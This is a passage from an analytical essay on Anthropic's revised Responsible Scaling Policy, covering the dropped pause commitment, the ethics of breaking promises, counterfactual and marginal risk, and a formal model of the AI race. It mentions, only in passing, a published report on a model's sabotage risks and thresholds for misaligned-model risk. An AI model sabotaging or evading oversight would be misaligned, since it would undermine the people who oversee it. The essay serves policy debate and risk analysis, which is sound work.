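In return, the company added two kinds of public document. One, the Risk Report, covers its released models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk, and must explain whether the benefits justify the dangers. Anthropic might justify going ahead with a dangerous model partly by pointing to its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what rivals' models already create. It must then explain how it compared itself with its rivals and what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If this argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on policy changes, must both approve the report. The old footnote had no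 such procedure.

The other document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic calls them public goals rather than hard commitments and says it will openly grade its own progress. By April it had met two of them, launching some ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report on data retention. Outsiders can't learn much from either yet, since launching a project is much easier than making it work.

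The company has kept revising the policy, strengthening some commitments and weakening others. In April it gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. It also clarified that it could still pause in cases the appendix doesn't cover, and by July it had promised in the policy to "strongly consider" doing so. The July revision narrowed an internal check. In February Anthropic had promised to show unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance, and had pointed out that employees could object if the public version left out too much. According to Anthropic's list of changes, it now has to show the full text to at least 200 employees, while the others get a version with minimal redactions.

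### The defense of the change

The fullest defense comes from Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite and set out his own views in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He works at Anthropic and is married to its president, so he has a large stake in the company, but he also helped to invent policies of this kind in 2023, before he joined it. His argument and the company's have four main premises:

1. The danger to the world depends on what all developers do, not just one.
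2. If a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones take the lead, and the danger may rise.
3. The threat of having to stop gave Anthropic a reason not to declare its models dangerous.
4. A company that isn't going to keep a promise should say so early and replace it with something it can achieve.

Almost nobody disputes that the danger depends on every developer. Williams and Freund, of the research group GovAI, agree that the collective action problem is real, but add that if it is the core problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation than it has. It also doesn't follow that a company may do anything that adds little to the total danger. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports the new policy, still thinks virtue ethics provides a reasonably strong case against imposing an existential risk on the planet. Anthropic took much the same view in its 2023 footnote, but it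 has since reversed its position on whether other people's recklessness can excuse its own risks.

The claim about stopping alone is a forecast, and harder to test. Karnofsky expects that in today's political climate a lone pause would make Anthropic look deluded, and that some rivals would treat it as an opportunity. Semafor reported that the chief executives of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators. Williams and Freund, however, think a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and that it could have spurred others to act. Karnofsky accepts that this could happen in some circumstances and says he can imagine a pause being a good idea, but he doesn't think anyone can specify those circumstances well enough in advance to promise one.

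Oliver Habryka wants Anthropic to stop scaling and campaign for a general pause, but he doesn't think the old policy should be its reason. He says it would look as though a foolish promise had forced the company to stop and it now wanted to hold everyone else back. This is a strong objection to the old policy, because a pause is a much weaker warning if observers can attribute it to a technicality. Mowshowitz worries about how the new policy will affect rivals. They will be less willing to make sacrifices when the company best known for caution says the consequences of stopping would be too serious.

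There is decent evidence that the old rule put pressure on the company's judgments. Anthropic found its thresholds far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, which also gave ambiguous results. On 10 February 2026 it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but admitted that this was getting harder to rule out and took more subjective judgment than it would like. Crossing it would have required the company, under the old policy, to make a case that it had reduced the risks of misaligned models to acceptable levels. Version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold two weeks later.

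Anthropic published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway, so it didn't use the judgment to avoid all scrutiny. But a company can't easily be fair when deciding whether its own expensive obligations apply. The usual remedy is to let someone else decide. Drivers have a reason to lie about their speed, so the police use radar instead of dropping the limit. Version 3.0 does only a little to move the decision outside the company, requiring an outside review only when a Risk Report both covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions. Companies also still have some temptation to understate risk, because one that admits its models pose a high absolute risk has more to explain than one that calls the risk low.

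Williams and Freund compare three options for Anthropic. It could have kept the promise and paused, which in its view would have ended its ability to do safety research at the frontier. It could have kept the promise and invoked the competitor clause when the time came, but it would then have been strongly tempted to argue that its own added risk was small. Or it could drop the promise early, explain why and add other measures. They prefer the third option, and even Mowshowitz was glad of the openness.

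The company could have been open sooner, though. Thomas says staff had wide access to early discussion of something like the new approach in January 2025, and Karnofsky began pushing for it the next month. Anthropic published versions 2.1 and 2.2 that March and May, and version 2.2 still opened with the public commitment not to train or deploy. The new approach was still a draft at that point, and the board approved the change only shortly before its release. But for about a year, outsiders relied on a promise that some of the people in charge of it wanted to remove.

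### Who relied on the promise

Anthropic's own statements suggest that people were entitled to rely on its policy, even though the company said from the start that it would update it. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, which welcomed the British government's support for such policies, Anthropic wrote that it was adopting its policy "unilaterally" and suggested that the commitment to pause was perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

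Anthropic's employees often went further. In 2023 a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when the company would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher there, answered that the conditions were very clear, quoted the relevant sentence in bold, and scolded the critic for not having read it. Habryka says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast, like Odysseus sailing past the Sirens. Some also told him that they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect their models from state-backed hackers.

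Hubinger replied in 2026 that he had been describing where the policy drew its lines, not promising that they would never move. He also said people should now put less faith in policies like this one, because they were meant to lead to regulation, which he thinks has become extremely unlikely. His reading of his old comment is possible, but someone who asks when a company would really pause is surely asking what it would do as well as what its policy says. A clear line doesn't answer that question if the company can redraw it.

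Karnofsky concedes that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", but he is surprised by how few specifics he has seen about who promised what, and who made important plans because of it. This is a fair challenge. There is written evidence that Anthropic made a strong promise, but the evidence that people chose jobs or softened their criticism because of it is mostly recollections, many of them from critics. Thomas, who has no obvious reason to exaggerate, partly settles the matter. He says that the first version and many employees' statements presented the commitments as much more ironclad than they turned out to be. He calls this poor judgment, including his own, and says it deserves criticism.

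### Why someone who judges by results can still object

1a3orn noticed that critics of the change tended to talk about duties and its defenders about the greater good. But even someone who cares only about results has at least two reasons to hold people accountable for breaking promises.

Breaking a promise harms people who planned around it. A researcher who joined Anthropic because it promised to pause at a certain point has spent years strengthening a company that may not pause. A lawmaker who thought the companies were restraining themselves may have dropped a bill. These harms are consequences too, and a company that considers only the effects of pausing from now on will leave them out.

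The other reason is that a promise can't bind anyone who reconsiders it from scratch whenever it comes due. *Rules Rather than Discretion*, a 1977 paper by the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, analyzes this problem. It calls a plan inconsistent over time if it is the best plan to announce in advance but no longer the best one to carry out later. In one example, a government wants nobody to build on a flood plain, so it announces that it won't build dams there. But people know that a sensible government will protect the houses once they exist, so they build them anyway and the government pays for the dams.

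Suppose a developer gains 10 units if others believe it will pause when its models become too dangerous, and loses 6 if it pauses. If it makes the promise and keeps it, it gains 4 overall. But by the time the pause is due, it already has the 10, and breaking the promise avoids the loss of 6. If it decides afresh at that point, it will break the promise. Anyone who foresees this won't believe the promise, so the developer gains 0 instead of 4.

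The units can also stand for benefits to the world. Perhaps the promise leads rivals to adopt their own safeguards, but the pause would let a reckless company take the lead. So good motives don't solve the problem. In the flood plain example, nobody believes the government's threat precisely because the government means well.

Karnofsky could answer that he is departing from the old plan because he has learned new things. He thinks the people who wrote the first policy knew too little to write good rules, and that a rigid commitment can force a company to make sacrifices that nobody believes will help. This is a good reply about the ambiguous thresholds, since few people foresaw how hard dangerous capabilities would be to measure. It is weaker about rivals, because people were discussing careless competitors in 2023 and Anthropic had written a clause about them by 2024. In version 3.0, the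 company says that the situation it fears has still not arisen.

Kydland and Prescott suggested making rules slow to change, for instance by having new rules take effect only after two years. Two years would be far too long for AI, but a few months' notice would have given people time to object or to change their plans. Anthropic has moved slightly the other way. Under version 2.2 of its policy, it had to publish changes before they took effect, and under version 3.0 it may publish them on the same day. This revision took about a year, and all of the friction was inside the company. Karnofsky says he wants some friction in future revisions, but less than there was in this one.

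Paul Christiano, an AI researcher whom Anthropic credits with helping to develop the idea behind its first policy, has proposed a way for consequentialists to keep their word. In *Integrity for Consequentialists* (2016), he describes choosing whatever action has the best consequences, while pretending that choosing an action would make everyone know he is the kind of person who does that. If he is tempted to break a promise, he considers the disadvantages of the other person having known all along that he would break it in these conditions.

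For Anthropic, the test is what would have happened if everyone had known in 2023 that it would drop its promise to pause once the politics turned unfavorable and the safeguards looked too hard to achieve alone. Fewer cautious researchers might have joined, and critics would have been harder to dismiss. OpenAI and Google DeepMind might have felt less pressure to write their own frameworks. If those losses would have been large, they count against breaking the promise, even though the company has already benefited from making it, but other considerations can outweigh them. Christiano's rule allows a person to break a promise if the other side would have accepted the exception in advance, and a clear, prominent competitor clause might have met that condition. Under the rule, much of the blame also falls on the original promise, which Habryka likewise says Anthropic should never have published.

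Outsiders can trust a company's promises less after it breaks one, without demanding that it keep a bad promise. Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic's continued use of the word "committed" and wants it to write "intending" instead. This seems a modest penalty, and it wouldn't harm a company that later did what it had intended. The penalty shouldn't be too severe, though, because if people punish open revision more than quiet neglect, companies will learn to neglect their promises quietly.

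### When hypocrisy is worth sparing

A similar worry applies to a company that campaigns for rules it doesn't yet follow. A reader of Mowshowitz's post felt betrayed by the change, but was distressed that people were punishing Anthropic more than OpenAI, which the reader thought took safety less seriously. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, makes a related argument in *Reformative Hypocrisy, and Paying Close Enough Attention to Selectively Reward It*, that critics should work out which kind of hypocrisy they are looking at before they attack AI companies for it.

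A company might believe that nobody should be allowed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can, without regulation. If it openly builds AGI anyway and uses its money and standing to campaign for regulation, Critch calls its hypocrisy reformative. He thinks this can do more good than abstaining, because it uses a dangerous industry's resources to reduce the danger. If the company instead declares regulation hopeless and carries on, he calls its hypocrisy erosive, because it weakens the norm the company claims to believe in. He thinks the worst case is a company that builds AGI in secret while condemning it, or that publicly calls for regulation while covertly undermining it.

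Version 3.0 fits this scheme fairly well. Anthropic recommends precautions for the whole industry, says that it can't commit to them alone, and promises to advocate for them. Whether this is reformative depends on how hard it advocates. Williams and Freund think it does less than its own logic suggests it should, though they recognize that the political climate is difficult. Mowshowitz complains that its leaders have rarely said plainly that they would welcome a general slowdown and that competition is forcing them to act as they do. The company has set a goal of publishing concrete proposals for rules that tighten as the risks grow. Critch's more generous description will fit if the company also lobbies for these proposals when they would hurt its own business, but not if it only publishes them.

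However, Critch's leniency doesn't fully apply to broken promises. A hypocrite fails to meet a standard that he thinks everyone should meet, and in the honest cases he misleads nobody. A company that breaks a promise has let down particular people who believed it. Campaigning for good laws may make the world safer, but it doesn't undo the decisions those people made because they relied on the promise.

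### What refusing the Pentagon is evidence of

In the same week that it published version 3.0, Anthropic refused to drop two other limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the company's models for any lawful purpose. After Anthropic refused, the government told federal agencies to stop using its products and labeled it a supply-chain risk, which also threatened its business with military contractors. Mowshowitz gives the company credit for keeping these limits, whether or not its choices were wise.

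Bayes' rule shows why it matters how hard a promise is to keep. Suppose there are two kinds of developer. A steadfast one usually keeps its promises even when that is hard, while a fair-weather one keeps them mainly when that is easy. An observer initially thinks a company is equally likely to be either kind. If a steadfast developer would keep a given promise with probability *s* and a fair-weather one with probability *f*, then a company that has kept it is steadfast with probability *s*/(*s* + *f*). The numbers below are invented.

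| | Chance that a steadfast developer keeps it (*s*) | Chance that a fair-weather developer keeps it (*f*) | Probability that a developer that kept it is steadfast |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Keeping it costs nothing** | 99% | 97% | 50.5% |
| **Keeping it costs a great deal** | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| **It costs a great deal but also brings rewards** | 90% | 40% | 69% |

Keeping a promise that requires no sacrifice raises the observer's estimate by half a percentage point, because nearly everyone keeps such promises. Between 2023 and 2026, Anthropic never broke its promise to pause, but this meant little because no pause came due, and a company with no intention of pausing would have had the same record. The stricter safeguards it activated in May 2025 are somewhat better evidence because they took real work, although Anthropic says it managed them at reasonable cost.

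The refusal probably belongs in the last row of the table. It put a lot of business at risk, but it also won Anthropic public sympathy and may have helped it keep employees who would have hated to see it give in. A company with no firm principles might have refused for those reasons. The observer should still think better of Anthropic, though less so than if the refusal had only hurt the company.

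The same observer also has to count the dropped promise. Suppose a steadfast developer had a 30% chance of making such a revision and a fair-weather one had an 80% chance. The refusal multiplies the odds that Anthropic is steadfast by 90/40, or 2.25, and the revision multiplies them by 30/80, or 0.375. The two events nearly cancel out, turning even odds into about 0.84 to 1, a probability of 46%. Someone who thinks even a steadfast company would have dropped an unworkable promise will end up well above 50%, while someone who thinks only a fair-weather company would have done so will end up far below it. People who saw the same events that week could therefore reasonably reach opposite opinions of the company.

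The refusal doesn't show that the restrictions were the right ones, or that Anthropic's models are safe. It was a single decision made under heavy publicity, so it is also little evidence of how the company behaves without public attention. And it involved limits on what a customer may do with a finished model rather than limits on building the next one.

It is also hard to reconcile with the reasoning behind version 3.0. Anthropic argued there that pausing alone would achieve little because others would continue. The Pentagon could likewise turn to other suppliers, and OpenAI soon made its own agreement with it, but Anthropic did not treat this as a reason to give in. On surveillance and weapons, it acted as if some things were wrong for it to do even if someone else would do them, which is roughly what it had written about catastrophic risk in 2023. The difference may be in what each decision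 put at stake. Anthropic risked revenue and the government's goodwill by refusing the Pentagon, while a long pause would risk its place at the frontier, which it considers essential to its mission. The refusal is therefore fairly good evidence that it will give up money for a principle, but weak evidence that it would give up the lead. Mowshowitz has promised to say publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period at an important cost to itself.

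## What would have happened without the developer

Anthropic's main reason for not giving up its lead is that less careful developers would take it. The philosopher Bernard Williams used the story of a young chemist named George to examine this kind of reason in *Utilitarianism* (1973), a book he wrote with J. J. C. Smart.

George has just finished his doctorate, his health is poor, and he can't find a job. His wife has to support the family, which is hard on their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. The older man replies that the laboratory will continue even if George refuses, and the job will go to another young chemist who has no scruples and will probably pursue the research with more zeal. The older man is offering George the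 job partly because this other chemist alarms him.

A utilitarian, who judges acts by how much happiness they produce overall, will tell George to take the job. Bernard Williams thought this answer was wrong and came from an idea he called negative responsibility. If only outcomes matter, George is as responsible for what he fails to prevent as for what he does. But many people think that each of us is specially responsible for our own acts. Williams also thought it was absurd, and an attack on a person's integrity, to demand that someone drop a commitment he has built his life around just because other people's plans have changed which act would produce the most happiness.

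Williams didn't think integrity should always outweigh consequences. In his other example, soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives, and their captain offers to free nineteen if a visitor named Jim kills one himself. Williams supposed that the utilitarian is probably right that Jim should do it. So anyone who cites George against an AI company has to explain why the company isn't more like Jim, especially if it could lower the risk of human extinction. But Jim knows what will happen if he refuses, whereas a developer is guessing what its rivals will build and how dangerous that will be.

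George's job also existed before anyone offered it to him. An engineer who takes a job at Anthropic is in roughly the same position, but the company's founders were not. They did something more like turning down George's job and opening a second weapons laboratory to do the work more carefully. The fact that the old laboratory will continue anyway does not justify opening a new one.

Critics sometimes accuse people who refuse such work of only wanting to keep their own hands clean, a charge Williams discusses in *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence*. In the 1973 book, he answers that this accusation adds nothing new to the argument. Critics who make it are asking the person to treat his objection as an unpleasant feeling, when he considers it a judgment that the work is wrong.

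### Impact, marginal risk and share of the total

A developer's counterfactual impact is easy to confuse with its marginal risk and its total contribution. Marginal risk is the risk the developer adds, given its rivals' models. Total contribution is its share of everything the industry does.

Suppose five companies sell models that could help a terrorist make a dangerous germ, and together they create a 10% chance of an attack. If this risk is divided equally, each company contributes 2 percentage points. But a terrorist who could use any of the other four models gains little from the fifth, so the fifth company's marginal risk might be only a tenth of a point. Its counterfactual impact depends on how the other four would have behaved if it had never existed. If its early success drew two of them into the business, it may have added several points. If its research made all the models harder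 to misuse, it may have lowered the total. A company can therefore honestly report a tiny marginal risk even if it has done a great deal of harm or good.

Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, used two rescue missions to show that total contribution is a poor guide to decisions. In the first, a hundred miners are trapped, and four people are needed to raise the lift that will save them. Four others are ready. If you join them, your share is twenty lives, but you have added nothing, and ten people you could have saved elsewhere will die. In the second, only four people are available, including you. Your share is twenty-five lives, and you could save fifty by going elsewhere, but then all hundred miners would die. Parfit concluded that people should ignore shares and compare what happens if they act with what happens if they don't. This is the basic case for judging a developer by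 its counterfactual impact.

### Estimating the difference

The usual defense of a careful developer can be written as a formula. Its presence lowers the risk of catastrophe by

*d* × (*w* − *c*) − *a*

where:

- *d* is the chance that it displaces a worse developer, so that it builds the first really dangerous system and the worse one doesn't.
- *w* is the risk of catastrophe if the worse developer builds that system first.
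- *c* is the risk if the careful developer does.
- *a* is the risk it adds by bringing dangerous systems forward, which leaves less time for safety research and for laws.

In online debate about Anthropic, one participant imagined an employee who thinks the risk is 15% if Anthropic builds AGI first and 30% if another company does. The difference, *w* − *c*, is 15 points. If Anthropic were certain to displace a worse company and did not speed up AI development, it would lower the risk by the full 15 points. The table shows the results under assumptions less favorable to Anthropic. Apart from the 15 points, its numbers are invented.

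| Chance of displacing a worse developer (*d*) | Speeding up adds 1 point (*a*) | Speeding up adds 3 points | Speeding up adds 6 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | Risk falls by 0.5 | Risk rises by 1.5 | Risk rises by 4.5 |
| **30%** | Risk falls by 3.5 | Risk falls by 1.5 | Risk rises by 1.5 |
| **60%** | Risk falls by 8 | Risk falls by 6 | Risk falls by 3 |

If speeding up adds 3 percentage points of risk, the company leaves the overall risk unchanged when *d* is 20%. If *d* is lower, the company makes the world more dangerous, even though it is twice as safe as its rivals. Nobody can measure *d* well enough to tell 10% from 30%, and *a* is at least as hard to measure. People who agree that Anthropic is the more careful company can therefore still disagree about whether it should exist.

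The 15 points are doubtful too. Another participant objected that if Anthropic built AGI first, other companies would probably build it soon afterwards, so the world would still face most of the danger from them. The person who had offered the figures agreed that the net effect was not simply the difference between them, but thought that the first company to succeed could influence what people use the technology for and what rules govern it. That is plausible, but it is a much weaker claim than that one company's risk would replace another's. If being first only lowered the risk from 30% to 25%, a company with a 30% chance of displacing a worse one would reduce the risk by 1.5 points, and a small amount of acceleration would cancel that out.

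The formula also leaves out what a company can do for safety without being first. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's safety framework, thinks a company at the frontier can develop cheap safety measures for others to adopt, try out policies that regulators could later require, and gather data on what advanced AI can do. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a rival builds the dangerous system first, and Anthropic's research lowers the risk in that case from 30% to 27%. The research then lowers the overall risk by 2.4 percentage points, even though Anthropic has displaced nobody. For a company that may well not be first, influencing rivals could easily matter more than displacing them.

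But influence can also do harm. Some critics think Anthropic does damage because it looks responsible, by drawing people who worry about AI into well-paid jobs where they stop objecting, or by making regulation seem less urgent. One commenter guessed that if an average AI company does 100 units of harm per dollar it spends, Anthropic does 75. The commenter also saw a significant chance, though below 50%, that Anthropic was the worst of the companies, because its concern for safety might reassure people enough to prevent good regulation. Nobody should take the numbers seriously, but they illustrate how a company can be better than its rivals and still leave the world worse off, a distinction people often miss.

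Anthropic's lobbying shows why a developer's influence is hard to judge. When New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, a safety bill, in 2025, Anthropic's policy chief, Jack Clark, warned that it might impose multimillion-dollar fines for minor technical violations, which he called a real risk to smaller companies. The bill's author replied that it covered only companies spending more than $100 million on computing for their final training runs. Anthropic later endorsed California's SB 53. Being a frontier developer gives a company more influence over policy, but outsiders have to check how it uses that influence.

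### Did Anthropic's founders speed up AI?

Critics base much of their case on the years before Anthropic existed. Dario Amodei, now its chief executive, co-led the OpenAI team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3, and several of his future co-founders worked with him. In January 2020 some of them published a paper on scaling laws, which describe how a language model improves as it gets more data, computing power and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). For GPT-3, Amodei wanted to use all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer at once, when people thought a few dozen chips was a lot. Some colleagues wanted to scale up more gradually. After OpenAI released GPT-3, DeepMind put more resources into language models.

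The founders' defense was that somebody else would soon have done the same. There is decent evidence against this, at least for those years. Google had invented the transformer, the design these models use, and had plenty of money. Yet its head of AI research couldn't persuade executives to pay for one giant model until ChatGPT frightened them in late 2022. Meta's leaders also turned their researchers down. The journalist Karen Hao, who wrote a history of OpenAI, concluded that even in Silicon Valley, other companies and investors didn't invest heavily in scaling until after ChatGPT. This doesn't show how long they would have waited, but two of the richest companies in the world had declined to do it, so calling it inevitable is too strong.

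A better defense starts from the premise that the founders sped up AI progress. If developers hold back while chips keep improving, someone can later use all those chips at once and make a sudden, disruptive jump. People call this a hardware overhang. Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI in those years, thinks in hindsight that the effect was real. He guesses that avoiding it was worth more than all the extra direct work that safety researchers would have done if progress had been slower. Critics answer that buying more chips leads manufacturers to make more of them, so racing to use up the overhang also helps create the next one.

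Strictly speaking, all of this is evidence about Anthropic's founders, not about the counterfactual impact of the company, which began in 2021. To judge the company, an observer has to consider what the founders would have done without it. Their departure weakened OpenAI and created another leading developer. If they had stayed, they might have made OpenAI more careful, or they might only have made it faster.

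Anthropic's own record is mixed. It trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. This restraint may have delayed the boom by some months. But by April 2023 Anthropic was telling investors it would need $1 billion over 18 months to build a model ten times more capable than the best then available. In October 2024 it was the first to release an agent that could operate a computer by itself, though the agent worked poorly. Each release gave rivals both a reason to hurry and an example of safety work to copy.

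An AI researcher who stopped working on capabilities for safety reasons about ten years ago wrote that he still finds it very hard to estimate how much difference this made. He had some good ideas years early, but he might have executed them badly. If he can't estimate the effect of his own career, outsiders probably can't estimate the effect of a company of thousands.

### When every developer has the same excuse

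The philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975) wrote that most people won't take the argument "if I don't do it, someone else will" very seriously when they consider particular cases. But he also found it very hard to challenge, especially for those who judge acts mainly by their consequences. One problem is that several people can use the argument at once. Suppose two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway, yet it would be absurd to conclude that neither did anything wrong.

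Marginal-risk reasoning counts only the risk that a release adds to what other developers already pose. If four companies are ready to release equally dangerous models, each can conclude that its own adds very little because of the other three. All four then release, and none admits to having caused the resulting danger. Each new model also raises the level of risk that companies compare the next one with, which makes the next release easier to excuse.

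In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) makes a similar point about absolute risk. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction in exchange for continuing to develop AI. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each release separately. If every new model had an independent 2% chance of ending the world, the chance of surviving 35 of them would be 0.98³⁵, or about 49%. The major developers can release 35 models quickly.

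Elon Musk and Sam Altman helped found OpenAI partly because they distrusted DeepMind under Google, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they distrusted Altman. Each new company promised to be the careful one, but they can't all be safer than the average of their rivals. If they all claim to be, at least one is wrong. The excuse may therefore be sound for one company and false for another, even though both make the same claim.

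In 1984 Parfit dealt with the two killers by arguing that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people, even if it makes no difference by itself. He included only the smallest group who could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. If each of four companies would have built the disastrous system had the others not, the group is those four, and a startup that could never have built it is not to blame. None of the four can then excuse itself by pointing to the others, but the argument doesn't determine how much blame each deserves. Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, objected that Parfit had assumed an easy, practical way to get from the total effects of a set of acts to responsibility for a single one.

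Parfit soon changed his mind. In a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), he wrote that the mistake had been his, and that we never need to appeal to what a group does together. We need only judge each act by the effects the person had reason to expect. Each person should hold back if doing so can't make things worse and there is even a slight chance that enough others will hold back too. But if holding back alone does some harm, each person has to predict what the others will do.

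Much of the argument about whether Anthropic should pause alone is about what would happen if no one else joined. If the pause would merely be useless, even a small chance that others would join is enough reason to try it. If it would hand the lead to someone reckless, the company has to weigh that risk against the chance that others follow. Suppose that pausing alone would raise the risk by 3 points, while a pause by everyone would lower it by 12. If the others follow with probability *p*, pausing is worthwhile when 12*p* is greater than 3(1 − *p*), which means that *p* has to be above 20%. A company that says "the others won't stop" therefore also has to say how unlikely it thinks they are to follow, and how much harm it would do by stopping alone.

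Others would look at motives instead. The chapter *Overdetermination and Obligation* rejects Parfit's earlier view and suggests that the intentions behind such acts make them wrong or permissible. This would distinguish a company that builds AI to keep a worse one out of the lead from a company that wants the money and uses its rivals as an excuse. Unfortunately, it would be hard to tell them apart by their public statements, which would be much the same.

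Some critics think no estimate could justify joining the race. They argue that even if several people are planning to murder Bob, you can't murder him yourself in a way that is slightly less likely to succeed. Defenders reply that refraining from murder usually means the victim lives, whereas if you refrain from building AGI, someone else may build it and everyone may die anyway. But in the example, too, others are planning to kill Bob whatever you do. A better reply is that a careful developer might save Bob, though whether that justifies joining depends again on estimates of the risk. The critics' other objection is harder to answer. Developers who treat the race as inevitable avoid responsibility for starting it, like a general who treats war as inevitable, and governments could still ban the most dangerous training runs.

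### Who does the sum, and how to check it

Another weakness of a developer's estimate of its own counterfactual impact is that nobody can check it afterwards, because nobody sees the world without the company. The company can say after a good outcome that it kept worse people out of the lead, and after a disaster that the disaster would have come sooner or been worse without its efforts.

The company's staff also have an interest in concluding that its impact is good, since that lets them keep their jobs, their shares and their good opinion of themselves. Joe Carlsmith, who joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its Claude models, is unusually frank about this in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He wrote that he would try to stay financially comfortable with leaving, or with his shares losing value, but recognized "some ongoing risk of distorting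 incentives". A commenter reasonably asked why he was taking shares at all, given that his evaluation might one day suggest that further training was unsafe. Critics have biases too, but few of them would lose a lot of money by changing their minds.

Publicly accepting the excuse that an action makes no difference also makes the excuse easier to abuse. Course notes from Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021*, which discuss Glover's paper, describe the worry that people would use it to rationalize all sorts of terrible behavior. One solution in the notes is to keep the idea secret. Outsiders who publish their judgments can't do that, and if they accept the excuse from one company, its rivals will quote them.

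Still, a researcher deciding whether to join a developer, or an investor deciding whether to fund one, has to act on some guess about what would happen without it. Refusing to guess usually amounts to assuming that the developer makes no difference. Häggström would require developers to show convincingly that a model's risk is small before they release it. This seems right for releases, but it helps less with deciding whether to stay in the field, because leaving also carries a risk if a careful company would hold back a reckless one.

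Some kinds of evidence could narrow the range. The best evidence of whether a developer sped up the field is what rivals were doing before its breakthrough. How quickly they matched it afterwards is ambiguous, since they may have been about to do it anyway or may have rushed to copy it. When OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, many researchers had already been experimenting with similar methods, but by one account it took OpenAI's success to persuade others to invest vast resources. Dated budgets, chip orders and internal memos would show whether that is true, and lawsuits sometimes make such documents public.

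Observers can estimate displacement by tracking staff, chips and customers. Staff can say where they would have worked otherwise. When chips are scarce, one developer's purchases leave fewer for its rivals, at least until production catches up. When a developer turns down business, outsiders can see who takes it. OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon soon after Anthropic refused to drop its limits, which suggests that displacement is high for ordinary sales. This is weaker evidence about who would reach a dangerous capability first, because a customer can switch suppliers much faster than a company can build a better model.

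Testing several developers' safeguards under the same conditions would help estimate the difference in risk, but the results would apply more to today's models than to the far more capable ones that the 15% and 30% refer to.

Developers could also publish their own ranges for *d*, *w*, *c* and *a*, with reasons, and say in advance what would change their minds. Outsiders could then check whether a company uses the same numbers everywhere, though publishing them wouldn't make them reliable. A company is giving at least one audience a wrong estimate if it tells investors that nobody else can match its technology for years but tells critics that somebody else would build the same thing within months.

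## Effects on the race between developers

A developer can be judged by whether its actions make rivals slower and more careful or faster and less careful. Anthropic has always claimed to aim for the first effect. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls this a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety.

A single act can both set an example of restraint and show every rival what is now possible. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that this prompted the Trump administration to act as the industry's gatekeeper. Anthropic had both effects on its rivals because it held the model back but announced what it could do.

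### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out mathematically how competition could make AI developers careless. Their model works like this:

1. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ*.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
3. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI.
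4. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' precautions make no difference.
5. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

When *µ* is small, a weak team can easily win by skimping on safety. When *µ* is large, skill mostly decides the race.

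Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If all *n* teams are equally careful, each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing. But it also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *µ*/(*en*), so the teams choose this level of safety, or total safety if the formula gives more than 1.

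Knowledge changes the calculation. A team that knows only its own capability takes more risk the weaker it is. If everyone's capability is public, the leader always wins, and its safety is its lead over the second team divided by *e*. With *µ* = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
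| **2 teams, enmity 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **5 teams, enmity 1** | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| **2 teams, enmity 0.5** | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| **5 teams, enmity 0.5** | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More enmity either raises the risk of disaster or leaves it unchanged. Adding teams usually does the same, but it can lower the risk when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own skill. With *µ* = 4 and enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%. Only weak teams gamble in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

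More surprisingly, having more information never makes the race safer, because a team that doesn't know it is behind has less reason to take risks. This complicates the case for more disclosure by developers, though the result concerns information about capability rather than safeguards. A developer could publish how it protects its model weights without revealing how far ahead it is.

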